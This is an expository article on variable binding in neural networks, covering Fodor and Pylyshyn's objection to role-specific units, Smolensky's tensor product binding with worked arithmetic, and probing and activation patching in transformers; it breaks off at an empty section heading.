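# Variable binding in neural networks and the Fodor-Pylyshyn objection to role-specific units

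## What it means to bind a filler to a role

Variable binding is the temporary linking of an item (the filler) to a place in a relation (the role), so that a system can use the link and later change it. In the standard example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same three parts but different meanings. Understanding them requires keeping track of who loves whom as well as who the people are. This is trivial for a conventional computer program but a hard design problem for a neural network. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous objection to neural networks as models of the mind on this problem.

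### Propositions, roles and fillers

A proposition is what a sentence states, and it is true or false. "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" state the same proposition. A role is a place in a relation. Loving has two roles: the agent, who loves, and the patient, who is loved. Giving has three: a giver, a recipient and a gift. A filler is whatever occupies a role on a given occasion, as John occupies the agent role in "John loves Mary". Roles differ from grammatical positions. In "Mary is loved by John", Mary is the subject but still the patient.

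Logicians write the proposition that John loves Mary as loves(John, Mary), with the agent in the first slot and the patient in the second. The words "variable" and "value" come from this tradition and from algebra. A role behaves like the *x* in an equation and a filler like the number that *x* stands for, so binding a filler to a role is the same operation as binding a value to a variable. Roles don't have to come from verbs. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) treats a string of letters the same way. The string "aba" has the filler *a* in the role "first letter", *b* in "second letter" and *a* again in "third letter".

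In *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, the psychologists Holyoak and Hummel (2000) set two requirements for a binding. It must be dynamic, meaning that the system can create and destroy it on the fly, because John may be the lover on one occasion and something else on the next. It must also be independent of the items it joins, so that the system uses the same representation of John whatever role he fills. Independence is the stricter requirement, and according to them, most network models with distributed codes (patterns spread over many units) fail it.

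Binding matters for inference. Suppose the rule is "if one person loves a second, and the second loves a third, then the first is jealous of the third", and the facts are that John loves Mary and Mary loves George. A person concludes that John is jealous of George. To reach the same conclusion, a system has to identify the Mary who is loved in one fact with the Mary who loves in the other, then assign John to the role of the jealous person and George to the role of the person he is jealous of. From a general resemblance between the facts and the rule, it could conclude only that somebody is jealous of somebody.

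### How a network stores anything at all

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers another's. Typically a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward, while the activations change with each new input. This makes binding difficult, because a listener who has just heard for the first time that John loves Mary cannot wait for long training to put the fact into the weights, so the activations have to represent it.

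The activations of a group of units, listed in order, form a vector. In a localist code each concept has its own unit, such as one for John, one for Mary and one for loving. In a distributed code each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky illustrates both with NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English. Its output is distributed. The vowel in "we" is a pattern in which the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" are at 1 and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" are at 0, and other sounds use the same units. Its input is localist. The network receives seven letters at a time, and each position has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter.

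NETtalk's input layer is a crude binding scheme. Position is the role, the letter is the filler, and the network records a letter's position by which pool contains its active unit. But the unit for *a* in the third position has nothing in common with the unit for *a* in the fourth. Both are role-specific features, meaning units that stand for a filler in only one role.

Distributed codes have an advantage that makes researchers reluctant to give them up. Similar things get similar patterns, so what a network learns about dogs carries over in part to cats. But they make the binding problem worse, as a toy example shows. Suppose four units stand for male, female, human and affection. Let JOHN be (1, 0, 1, 0), MARY (0, 1, 1, 0) and LOVES (0, 0, 0, 1). The simplest way to represent all three at once is to add them:

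JOHN + LOVES + MARY = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 2, 1)

Adding them in the order MARY, LOVES, JOHN gives (1, 1, 2, 1) again, because order doesn't affect a sum. The vector therefore doesn't encode who loves whom.

A symbol system, such as a computer program, can store loves(John, Mary) as a list in which each symbol's position determines its role. To store loves(Mary, John), the program puts the same symbols in the opposite slots. JOHN is a constituent of both lists, which means that it has meaning in its own right and is present whenever the whole list is present. A neural network has no slots to move symbols between. Its units stay in place, as Holyoak and Hummel point out, much as neurons do in the brain, and only their activity changes from moment to moment. The network therefore represents a proposition as a pattern of activity, and it is unclear whether JOHN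 is part of that pattern in anything like the sense in which it is part of the list.

### Six tests for a binding mechanism

A mechanism that handles "John loves Mary" may fail on slightly more complex material. The cases below test for different failures, and a proposal can pass some but not others. Several go back to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who in 2002 set four challenges for theories of how the brain handles language. Many of the examples come from *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, in which van der Velde and de Kamps took up those challenges.

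*Role reversal* is the case already described, in which the system must represent "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" differently. Passing this test alone proves little. Van der Velde and de Kamps describe a simple way to pass it, with one specialised neuron that responds to the words in the order cat, chases, mouse and another that responds to the opposite order. The visual system detects the direction of a moving bar in much the same way. But there are few directions of motion and a practically unlimited number of sentences, so any sentence without its own neuron would go unrecognised.

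A network that marks agents and patients correctly can still lose the information about which bindings belong together when it represents several propositions at once. This loss is called crosstalk. If the network represents "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" by activating John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and both verbs, its state fits four different situations, since either man could be the lover and either woman the beloved. With three such propositions, the number rises to 36. Vision has the same difficulty. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a red apple beside a green pear. A network that represents color and shape separately ends up with red, green, apple and pear all active, which would fit a green apple and a red pear equally well. This is usually called the superposition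 catastrophe.

One natural way to prevent crosstalk is to tie each filler to its verb, so that John becomes the agent of loving and Bill the agent of hating. This separates the four situations just described, but it fails when both verbs are the same. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" produces exactly the same set of bindings as "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", because in both, John and Bill are agents of loving and Mary and Sally are patients of loving. The system needs some way to tell one instance of loving from the other. Jackendoff called this the problem of 2 and illustrated it with a sentence about a little star beside a big star. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* expresses the difficulty as star + star = 2 star. Adding a vector to itself gives a longer copy of the same vector, which does not represent two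 stars. Tying each star to its own adjective is not quite enough either. Gayler shows that under the simplest such scheme, a little star and a red star have the same representation as one little red star.

In "John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a pen", John and Mary are each both a giver and a recipient. Van der Velde and de Kamps use the sentence against models that bind by timing, in which units that belong together fire together. In such a model, they argue, the pattern would be the same if John gave the pen and Mary the book. Keeping two copies of each person, one per role, would distinguish the two cases. They object to copies mainly because the system would have no link between what it learns about the same thing in different roles. For example, it could learn that cats chase mice using one code for "cat", and that dogs bite cats using another, without representing that both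 facts are about the same kind of animal.

In embedding, a whole proposition must fill a role while keeping its own roles and fillers intact. In "Sue knows that John loves Mary", the proposition that John loves Mary fills the role of what Sue knows. The system must keep the two levels separate to distinguish this from "John knows that Sue loves Mary". It must also not treat the inner proposition as asserted on its own, since "Sue doubts that John loves Mary" does not assert that John loves Mary. Relative clauses raise the same problem. In "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse", the cat is the patient of the biting and the agent of the chasing, and the whole phrase "the cat that the dog bites" fills the agent role of "chases".

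One test of binding is whether a system can handle a new filler. Anyone who learns that Dumbledore is headmaster of Hogwarts can immediately understand "Dumbledore chases the mouse" without having seen the sentence before. In the milder version of the test, the filler is familiar but has never occurred in the role in question, as when a system has seen John only as an agent and must now handle John as a patient. In the harder version, the filler is entirely new. The difference matters a great deal when interpreting results. *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* notes that several earlier networks succeeded when the test sentences drew on the same pool of fillers as the training sentences, which leaves open how they would have handled entirely new fillers.

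Holyoak and Hummel describe a network called the Story Gestalt model, which Mark St. John trained in the early 1990s on a million short texts built from 136 concepts. In these texts, people decided to go somewhere and then drove there. When he gave the model a new proposition, that George had decided to go to the airport, it typically filled in the restaurant or the beach as the place George drove to. It had learned which destinations were common but had not learned the rule that people drive to the place they decided to go to. Similarly, a person taught to answer 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3 will answer 4 with 4. Holyoak and Hummel argued that a standard network of the time could not, because it had stored three associations and had no variable to which it could bind a fourth number. Their argument concerned the feed-forward and recurrent networks of the 1990s, and experiments are needed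 to test whether it extends to newer designs.

### Transformers, and two ways of looking inside them

The most important newer design is the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model's basic task is to predict the next token. The network first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. The token "Mary" gets the same starting vector in "John loves Mary" and in "Mary loves John", apart from information about its position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and the model computes its prediction from the last token's updated vector.

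*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most researchers now use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no computing of its own. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and information a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) still describes transformers in these terms, with each block reading from the stream and writing back into it.

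Most layers have two parts, attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron. The multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains multiple attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much to take from that token and each earlier one, reads some of the information in their residual streams, and adds a transformed copy to the current token's stream. In "John loves Mary", for instance, a head could copy information about "loves" into the vector for "Mary", so that the vector contains information about Mary's role as well as her identity. Only experiments can settle whether trained models do this, and in what form.

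Such a network has one advantage over the toy network with four units, because each token has its own vector and the two stars in Jackendoff's sentence therefore start out with separate representations. The binding problem remains, because the model still has to work out which star is little. To answer a question about that star, it must also bring the relevant information together in the vector from which it predicts the next word.

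A residual stream is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers need tools to find out what it holds. One such tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off the network's internal vectors by taking a weighted sum of activations and applying a cut-off. To look for roles, one could collect a model's vectors for nouns in thousands of sentences, train a probe to sort agents from patients, and check its accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy means that the information is "linearly accessible", as *Through the Bottleneck (2026)* puts it, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also be detecting something that correlates with being an agent, such as coming early in the sentence or naming a living thing.

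To find out what information a model uses, researchers can use activation patching, in which they save some of the model's activations on one input and paste them into the corresponding place while it processes another. In an example from *PatchLens (2026)*, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If pasting one vector from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer toward "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference. If the answer stays the same, the information is elsewhere, so researchers repeat the swap across many layers, token positions and pairs of inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among the technique's other names. A natural test of binding is to paste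 activations from a run on "Mary loves John" into a run on "John loves Mary" and ask the model who loves whom.

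## Role-specific units and Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to them

Applied to propositions, NETtalk's input scheme uses one unit for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate different units. Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed this idea for about two pages in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and concluded that it fails. They did not name their argument, but it can be called the "role-reduplication objection" because it starts from the need to duplicate every concept for every role.

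Those two pages are part of a longer attack on connectionism, the program of explaining the mind through networks of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called classical architecture, which holds that complex mental representations have constituents and that mental processes respond to this structure. On this view, the symbol for "John loves Mary" literally contains the symbol for Mary, and a single rule can take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P. Role-specific units seemed to let connectionists represent who did what to whom without accepting either claim.

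### Where the proposal came from

Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the idea to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoting the phrase "role-specific descriptors that represent the conjunction of an identity and a role". Hinton had arrived at such descriptors while working on two different problems.

With distributed codes, it is hard for a network to hold two items at once if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Their solution was a separate group of units, or module, for each role. The chimpanzee pattern goes into the agent module and the onion pattern into the patient module, while a third group of units represents the relationship of liking and controls how the other two interact. Each role has a fixed place, but any item can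 occupy either module, and its code is still spread over many units.

Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, illustrated the other problem, reading, with a network that James McClelland and David Rumelhart had described in 1981. The network recognizes four-letter words. It has a separate unit for each letter in each position, such as one for H as the first letter and another for H as the second, which makes 104 letter units for an alphabet of 26. It also needs four copies of the information about which strokes make an H, one for each position.

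Hinton explained why networks end up with this arrangement. A part-whole relationship involves a part, a whole and the part's role in the whole. A record in a computer program has a separate field for each role, and the field holds a pointer to whatever fills that role. A connection between two units has no equivalent of a field, so the unit at the end of the connection has to represent both the field and its contents.

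He saw two advantages in this. The network can recognize two H's at once without both competing for a single store of knowledge about H. Each unit also represents a letter in a particular position, which is the useful cue for recognizing a word. But he listed drawbacks too. It is unclear how, if at all, the four units for H relate to one another. Lower levels of a hierarchy get fewer and fewer units for each part. And unless every unit connects to every other, it is not obvious how the network could absorb new knowledge without growing new connections. He thought the arrangement might be tolerable for shallow, man-made hierarchies such as spelling. It would not work for ordinary scenes, where a room may contain a picture of another room and the viewer needs the same knowledge to recognize both.

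One of Hinton's remedies was to keep the role-specific units only as a temporary store. A single recognizer looks at one letter position at a time, and each result switches on the unit for that letter in that position. The network then has to store its knowledge of H only once, but it must read the letters one after another. Hinton called this choice between shared knowledge and parallel recognition a dilemma for connectionists. He was aware of the duplication problem, and much of his paper is about how to avoid it.

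### Units without parts

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the proposal, the belief that John loves Mary is the set {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}, where a plus sign marks a feature as present. (They use "agent" and "actor" interchangeably with "subject", and "patient" interchangeably with "object".) Each feature is primitive, that is, it has no meaningful parts.

John-subject and John-object therefore have nothing in common except the word "John" in their labels. A person wrote those labels, and they have no effect on what the network computes. If an engineer renamed the John-object unit "has-a-handle", the network would behave exactly as before.

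Fodor and Pylyshyn had already made the same point with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears. The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains "A", whereas the "A&B" unit is only connected to the "A" unit. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs new units and a new connection, while the tape machine needs no change.

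Because the units share no parts, what the network learns about John as an agent also doesn't transfer to the John-as-patient unit, as with the two codes for "cat" earlier. A designer could connect both units to common features such as "male" and "human", or to a third unit for John in general, but nothing in the scheme guarantees those connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn add in a footnote that the scheme therefore doesn't explain systematicity, since it gives no reason why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

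Fodor and Pylyshyn object that a set's subsets cannot stand in for a sentence's constituents, because the two don't match. The set for "John loves Mary" has seven non-empty subsets. Five correspond to constituents, namely "John", "loves", "Mary", the verb phrase "loves Mary" and the whole sentence. The other two, {+John-subject; +loves} and {+John-subject; +Mary-object}, correspond to no constituent.

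Taken alone, this is probably the weakest step in the argument. It depends on a grammar in which "loves Mary" is a unit and "John loves" is not, but the logical notation loves(John, Mary) uses neither grouping. A defender of feature sets could also list the subsets that count as units. The mismatch is a more serious problem when one set has to describe more than one proposition.

### Two propositions in one set

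Consider the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Pooling the features of the two propositions gives:

{+John-agent; +loves; +Mary-patient; +Bill-agent; +hates; +Sally-patient}

The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same set. This is the crosstalk described earlier, and it is worse than the count of four readings suggested, because that count included only cases where each person appears in one proposition. Fodor and Pylyshyn's list of confusable beliefs includes the belief that John hates both Mary and Sally while Bill loves Mary. If people can love or hate more than one person, the two agents, two verbs and two patients allow eight facts, and 193 combinations of those facts use all six features.

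Because of crosstalk, subsets also cannot serve as parts. All eight possible facts are subsets of the pool, so a network that inferred P from "P and Q" by picking out a subset could just as well infer that John loves Sally.

Hinton and colleagues had acknowledged that a network with one group of units per role can represent only one structure at a time unless it has several copies of the whole arrangement. They didn't see this as a serious defect, because people also seem able to process very few structures of the same general type at once.

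The scheme needs few units to represent a single proposition. For a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns and 100 two-place verbs, it needs 2,000 noun units, one for each noun in each role, and 100 verb units. Those 2,100 units can represent any one of 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, propositions. The large numbers in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument therefore arise only because a thinker sometimes has to hold several propositions at once.

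Thinkers, however, do have to represent more than one proposition at once. The single belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally contains two propositions, and the earlier inference about John's jealousy of George needs two facts together. A network that processed the propositions one at a time would have to store John and Mary somewhere while it worked on Bill and Sally, and the stored record would need its own bindings.

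### Counting the features

Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a repair that puts more information into each feature. Instead of a feature for John as an agent, the network gets one for John as the agent who loves Mary. Their printed example is "+John-agent-hates-Mary-object", but "hates" looks like a slip for "loves", since the feature is part of their representation of the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally.

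A less extreme option is to tag each noun with its role and its verb but leave out the partner. John as the agent of loving would then be a different feature from John as the agent of hating. In the small vocabulary this takes 1,000 × 2 × 100 = 200,000 features. The scheme fails when the same verb occurs twice, which is Jackendoff's problem of 2 again.

Adding the partner removes that confusion but requires 100 million features. Strictly, John as the agent of loving Mary and Mary as the patient of John's loving are two features, but they always occur together, so one feature can represent both. The network then has one feature for every proposition it can represent, so it no longer combines anything and amounts to a list of propositions.

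Fodor and Pylyshyn don't discuss a compromise in which a network has features for pairs: one for each agent with each verb (100,000), one for each verb with each patient (100,000) and one for each agent with each patient (1 million). With these 1.2 million features, the network can represent any two propositions at once without ambiguity. For "John loves Mary" to seem present when it isn't, its three pairs would have to come from the two propositions that are present, so one of those would have to supply at least two of the pairs. But any two of the pairs name John, loving and Mary, so that proposition would be "John loves Mary" itself. Three propositions can create ambiguity: "John loves Sally", "John hates Mary" and "Bill loves Mary" together activate all three pairs for "John loves Mary".

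| Each feature stands for | Features needed | Added by one new noun | An example that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noun in a role, or a verb | 2,100 | 2 | John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally |
| A noun in a role of one verb | 200,000 | 200 | John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally |
| A pair drawn from agent, verb and patient | 1.2 million | 2,201 | John loves Sally, John hates Mary and Bill loves Mary |
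| A whole proposition | 100 million | 200,100 | John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally |

The column for new nouns shows a problem that the totals don't. Somebody who learns the name Dumbledore can use it at once in any role with any verb. A network with a feature for every proposition would need 200,100 new units, each with suitable connections, before it could do the same. Verbs with more roles make the problem much worse, since a hundred three-place verbs such as "give" would require a further 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 100, or 100 billion, features.

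Fodor and Pylyshyn put the number of features for a real language on the order of the number of its sentences, rather than closer to the size of its dictionary, as one might have hoped. They leave the reader to do the calculation, assuming a distinct belief for every grammatical English sentence of up to fifteen words and about five roles per belief. As a hint, they cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

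Suppose there are about as many 20-word sentences as seconds in the history of the universe, or 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. If each additional word multiplies the number of sentences by a constant, that constant is about 7.6, and there are roughly 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> sentences of up to fifteen words. A separate feature for each sentence in each of five roles makes 10<sup>14</sup> features, about a thousand times the number of neurons in a human brain. The assumption of constant growth is crude, but even if the result is a hundred times too high, there are still more features than neurons.

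People understand new sentences on first hearing, and nobody can tell in advance which ones they will hear. If each possible belief depends on its own primitive features, a person must have those features before hearing the sentence. People would therefore need the features even for thoughts that nobody ever thinks.

### "Because", and features with syntax

Even 100 million features are not enough. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the enriched features can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Both sentences activate the same three features, one for John's loving Mary, one for Bill's hating Sally and one for "because".

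"Because" is a relation with two roles, the thing explained and the thing that explains it. Here whole propositions fill these roles, so the original problem recurs one level up. Tagging each proposition as an explanation or as a thing explained would double the number of features, and crosstalk would return as soon as a thought contained two explanations. Giving each complete explanation its own feature would require 100 million × 100 million, or 10<sup>16</sup>, features. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that presumably nobody would want primitive features for these. The footnote considerably strengthens the main argument, because "Sue doubts that John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" adds another level, and each level needs a new and larger stock of features.

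The alternative to what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a "grotesque explosion of primitives" is to give the features internal structure. The network would then have a feature such as +((John agent) loves (Mary object)), made from reusable parts by rules that also determine what the combination means. The number of primitives falls to roughly the size of the vocabulary, and embedding is no longer a special problem. But the parts of this feature stand in the same relations, including roles, as the constituents of the sentence "John loves Mary". Sets of primitive features were meant to replace those relations, so for Fodor and Pylyshyn, bringing the relations back is "to give up the game".

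Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can have syntax. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a symbol-processing computer, and the machine's language can have any amount of structure. They argue that such a network is classical at the level of thought, and that its units merely explain how the brain or computer carries out the thinking. They also say that nobody had given any indication of how else a connectionist architecture could get the power of structured symbols.

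### Four premises and the replies to them

The objection rests on four premises:

1. Role-specific features are atomic, so John-as-agent and John-as-patient share no component.
2. All the features active at one time form a single unordered pool, so only the features themselves can show which bindings belong together.
3. The only ways to keep bindings apart are to add more primitive features or to give the features internal syntax.
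4. A network whose features have syntax merely implements a classical system.

If all four premises are true, a network with role-specific units either needs an unmanageable number of features or is a classical architecture under another description. Replies to the argument differ mainly in which premise they deny.

When a network binds by taking products of vectors, as in Smolensky's tensor products, role-specific features are not atomic. The network uses a fixed rule to build the code for John-as-agent from a vector for John and a vector for the agent role, so the codes for John in different roles are systematically related. Fodor and Pylyshyn may have read Hinton too narrowly here. They cite the pages of the 1986 chapter that introduce the agent and patient modules, but about twenty pages later Hinton and colleagues require that a network be able to generate the combined pattern from separate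 patterns for identity and role, and to recover both from it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought their case did not depend on whether a network uses single units or distributed patterns. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, notes that they defend this in one sentence of a footnote, where they claim that nothing changes if each node in their "A&B" network is a pattern over a cluster of units. He thinks the sentence contains a real argument, but that it works only if each pattern has its own cluster. If two thoughts are different patterns over the same units, a network that has the units for one also has the units for the other. The remaining question is whether some mechanism ensures that a network able to produce one pattern can also produce the other. Lormand calls this a programming problem and says that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think it insoluble.

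Sharing units among nouns also reduces the number of units needed. Ten units that are either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough for 1,000 nouns, so an agent module and a patient module need only twenty units between them. The number of units is then no longer the main problem. But what the network learns through the agent module's connections doesn't automatically carry over to the patient module, so duplicated learning remains a problem. Crosstalk also remains, because a network that simply adds together the codes for John-as-agent, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent and Sally-as-patient loses the information about which agent goes with which patient, however each code is constructed. Denying that the features are atomic answers the complaint that John-as-agent and John-as-patient are unrelated, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of representing several propositions at once.

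That help can come from keeping some bindings separate from others. Units that belong together might fire at the same moment and out of step with the rest, or the network might make temporary links between them. A cruder way is to copy the whole arrangement. Ten copies of the 2,100 units, or 21,000 units in all, can hold ten simple propositions without crosstalk. But each copy needs its own version of the network's knowledge about loving and hating, and to represent "because", the network still needs a way to refer to one copy as the cause and another as the effect. A transformer's separate token vectors might also keep bindings separate.

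The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for a third possibility besides more primitives and syntax. Lormand illustrates it with two thoughts, that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar and that there is a white cup with coffee and sugar. In a classical system, each thought has a symbol for "white" as a literal part. In van Gelder's alternative, the representation contains no such part, but a general and reliable process can build it from the symbols for "white", "sugar" and the rest, and can recover those symbols from it. Lormand replies that such representations work like abbreviations, because the system has to regenerate the symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar, and keep them tied together, before it can use one to plan breakfast. Once it has done that, it has a structure with parts. His reply would lose its force if a network could draw the right inferences from the whole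 representation without first recovering the symbols.

The pair features in the table are a more modest alternative. They are primitive features without syntax, and there are 1.2 million of them, which is a large number but not an absurd one. They work for two propositions but become unreliable with three. This is a serious fault in a theory of unlimited competence but a smaller one in a theory of human performance, because people also make mistakes when they have to keep several similar facts in mind.

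One can also grant that networks need syntax but deny that this makes them mere implementations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue that structured representation can't be the main point of disagreement, since many connectionists had already tried to build it into networks. Lormand distinguishes whether a network implements some language of thought from whether it implements one that classical theorists had already designed. Fodor and Pylyshyn need only the first to be true. A network could therefore have syntax, as they insist it must, and still work in a way that no earlier symbolic model had described.

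## Binding by multiplying role and filler vectors

In 1981, seven years before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a way to build role-specific codes out of parts. His semantic network gave each role its own pool of units, but he also suggested a version in which, as Smolensky describes it, each unit stands for a conjunction of one feature of the object, one of the relation and one of the role. Hinton and colleagues developed this idea, usually called distributed conjunctive coding, in their 1986 chapter.

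Suppose JOHN has the features male and human, and MARY has female and human. The role of kisser has the features "acts" and "feels", and the role of person kissed has "undergoes" and "feels". With three features for people and three for roles, the network needs nine units, one for each pairing. John as the kisser switches on male-acts, male-feels, human-acts and human-feels. John as the person kissed switches on male-undergoes, male-feels, human-undergoes and human-feels. The rule that generates the two codes makes them share two of their four active units.

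Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about renaming units is weaker here, because the overlap between John's two codes doesn't depend on the labels. A connection from the human-feels unit has its effect whichever role John occupies, so part of what the network learns about him in one role carries over to the other. This conflicts with the first premise of the objection, that role-specific features are atomic.

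In the 1986 chapter, the code for a whole is the sum of patterns that each combine a role with its filler, plus extra features that belong only to the whole. The combined pattern for John-as-agent doesn't contain John's own pattern as a part, so it is debatable whether the summed patterns count as constituents.

### Tensor products

Smolensky generalized conjunctive coding, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network represents the filler as a vector **f** and the role as a vector **r**. To bind them, it multiplies every entry of **f** by every entry of **r** and stores the products in a table with one row per filler unit and one column per role unit. This table is the tensor product **f** ⊗ **r**. It needs one unit for every pair of filler and role units. To represent a structure with several bindings, the network adds their tables.

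For example, let AGENT be (1, 0), PATIENT (0, 1), JOHN (1, 2) and MARY (3, 1). Then JOHN ⊗ AGENT is a table with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and MARY ⊗ PATIENT has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum, the code for "John loves Mary", has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The code for "Mary loves John" has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the scheme passes the role-reversal test. The code leaves out the verb, but the network could bind it to a third role in the same way.

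In this example, the first column of the table is a copy of the agent's vector and the second is a copy of the patient's. This happens whenever each role has its own single unit, which makes the scheme the same as Hinton's separate agent and patient modules. NETtalk's input is simpler still, because each filler also has a single unit. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data were tensor products.

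The scheme offers something new when the roles are also distributed. If AGENT stays (1, 0) but PATIENT becomes (0.6, 0.8), the two roles overlap. "John loves Mary" then has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and neither column is a copy of the vector for John or Mary.

### Recovering a filler from the table

To find the agent, the network multiplies each row of the table by the agent's role vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With the first pair of role vectors, the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) give 1 and 2, which is JOHN. With the overlapping roles, the same procedure gives (2.8, 2.6), which is JOHN plus 0.6 times MARY. Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion". When the role vectors have equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. An attention head in a transformer retrieves information by closely related arithmetic.

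The network can remove the intrusion by retrieving with a different vector, called the dual of the role. The dual of AGENT, here (1, −0.75), gives 1 when multiplied by AGENT and 0 when multiplied by PATIENT. Multiplying the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8) by it gives exactly (1, 2). Multiplying them by the dual of PATIENT, (0, 1.25), gives exactly (3, 1). Duals exist as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A network with *n* role units can therefore perfectly separate at most *n* roles.

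The overlap between roles has a benefit as well. The similarity of two bindings, measured by the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles:

(**f** ⊗ **r**) · (**f′** ⊗ **r′**) = (**f** · **f′**) × (**r** · **r′**)

With AGENT at (1, 0) and PATIENT at (0, 1), the roles have zero similarity. The patterns for John-as-agent and John-as-patient then have nothing in common, so training a simple output unit on one does not affect its response to the other. With the overlapping roles, the similarity is 0.6, so the unit trained on John as an agent responds 60% as strongly to John as a patient. The designer can thus choose how much learning transfers between roles. The duals keep retrieval exact, but they also amplify any noise in the table.

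A network that needs more roles than it has role units can give them random vectors and accept some error. Smolensky calculated that two random role vectors of 100 numbers overlap by about 0.08 on average, and that the expected interference from other fillers adds up to the size of the correct filler after about 13 bindings. With 1,000 numbers, this happens after about 40. These estimates are conservative because they ignore the cancellation of errors with opposite signs. A system with a separate register for each role can't store another filler once its registers are full, but with random role vectors the quality of every retrieved filler declines gradually as bindings are added. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

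The network can do all of this with units that multiply their inputs. One set of units represents the filler, another represents the role, and a grid of binding units computes their products. The network can add a structure's bindings to the grid one at a time, or use duplicate filler and role units to create several at once. Smolensky pointed out that the number of bindings a network can create at once is therefore independent of the number it can hold. Vision seems to have the same property, since people can bind features to locations in only a small region at a time but maintain a rich scene.

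### Crosstalk in the sum

Adding tables together loses information as soon as there are two propositions. Let BILL be (0, 1) and SALLY (2, 2), and return to the simple roles, so that the columns are easy to read:

| Represented | Agent column | Patient column |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Bill loves Sally | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Both together | (1, 3) | (5, 3) |
| John loves Sally | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
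| Bill loves Mary | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Both together | (1, 3) | (5, 3) |

The two totals are identical because in both cases the network adds the same four tables, JOHN ⊗ AGENT, BILL ⊗ AGENT, MARY ⊗ PATIENT and SALLY ⊗ PATIENT. Neither choosing better vectors nor adding the verbs as a third role would help. Smolensky gives the same example with letters, in which the sum of the codes for the strings "ab" and "cd" equals the sum for "ad" and "cb".

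The same arithmetic limits what a network can learn about single propositions. Suppose John and Mary are one couple, Bill and Sally are another, and a designer wants an output unit that switches on for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" but stays off for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary". If the unit only takes a weighted sum of the table and applies a threshold, no weights will work. The tables for the first two sentences add up to the same total as the tables for the last two, so the first two weighted sums can't both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it. Smolensky proves a general version of this and concludes that some tasks need an additional layer of units for combinations of bindings.

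### Paying for an index

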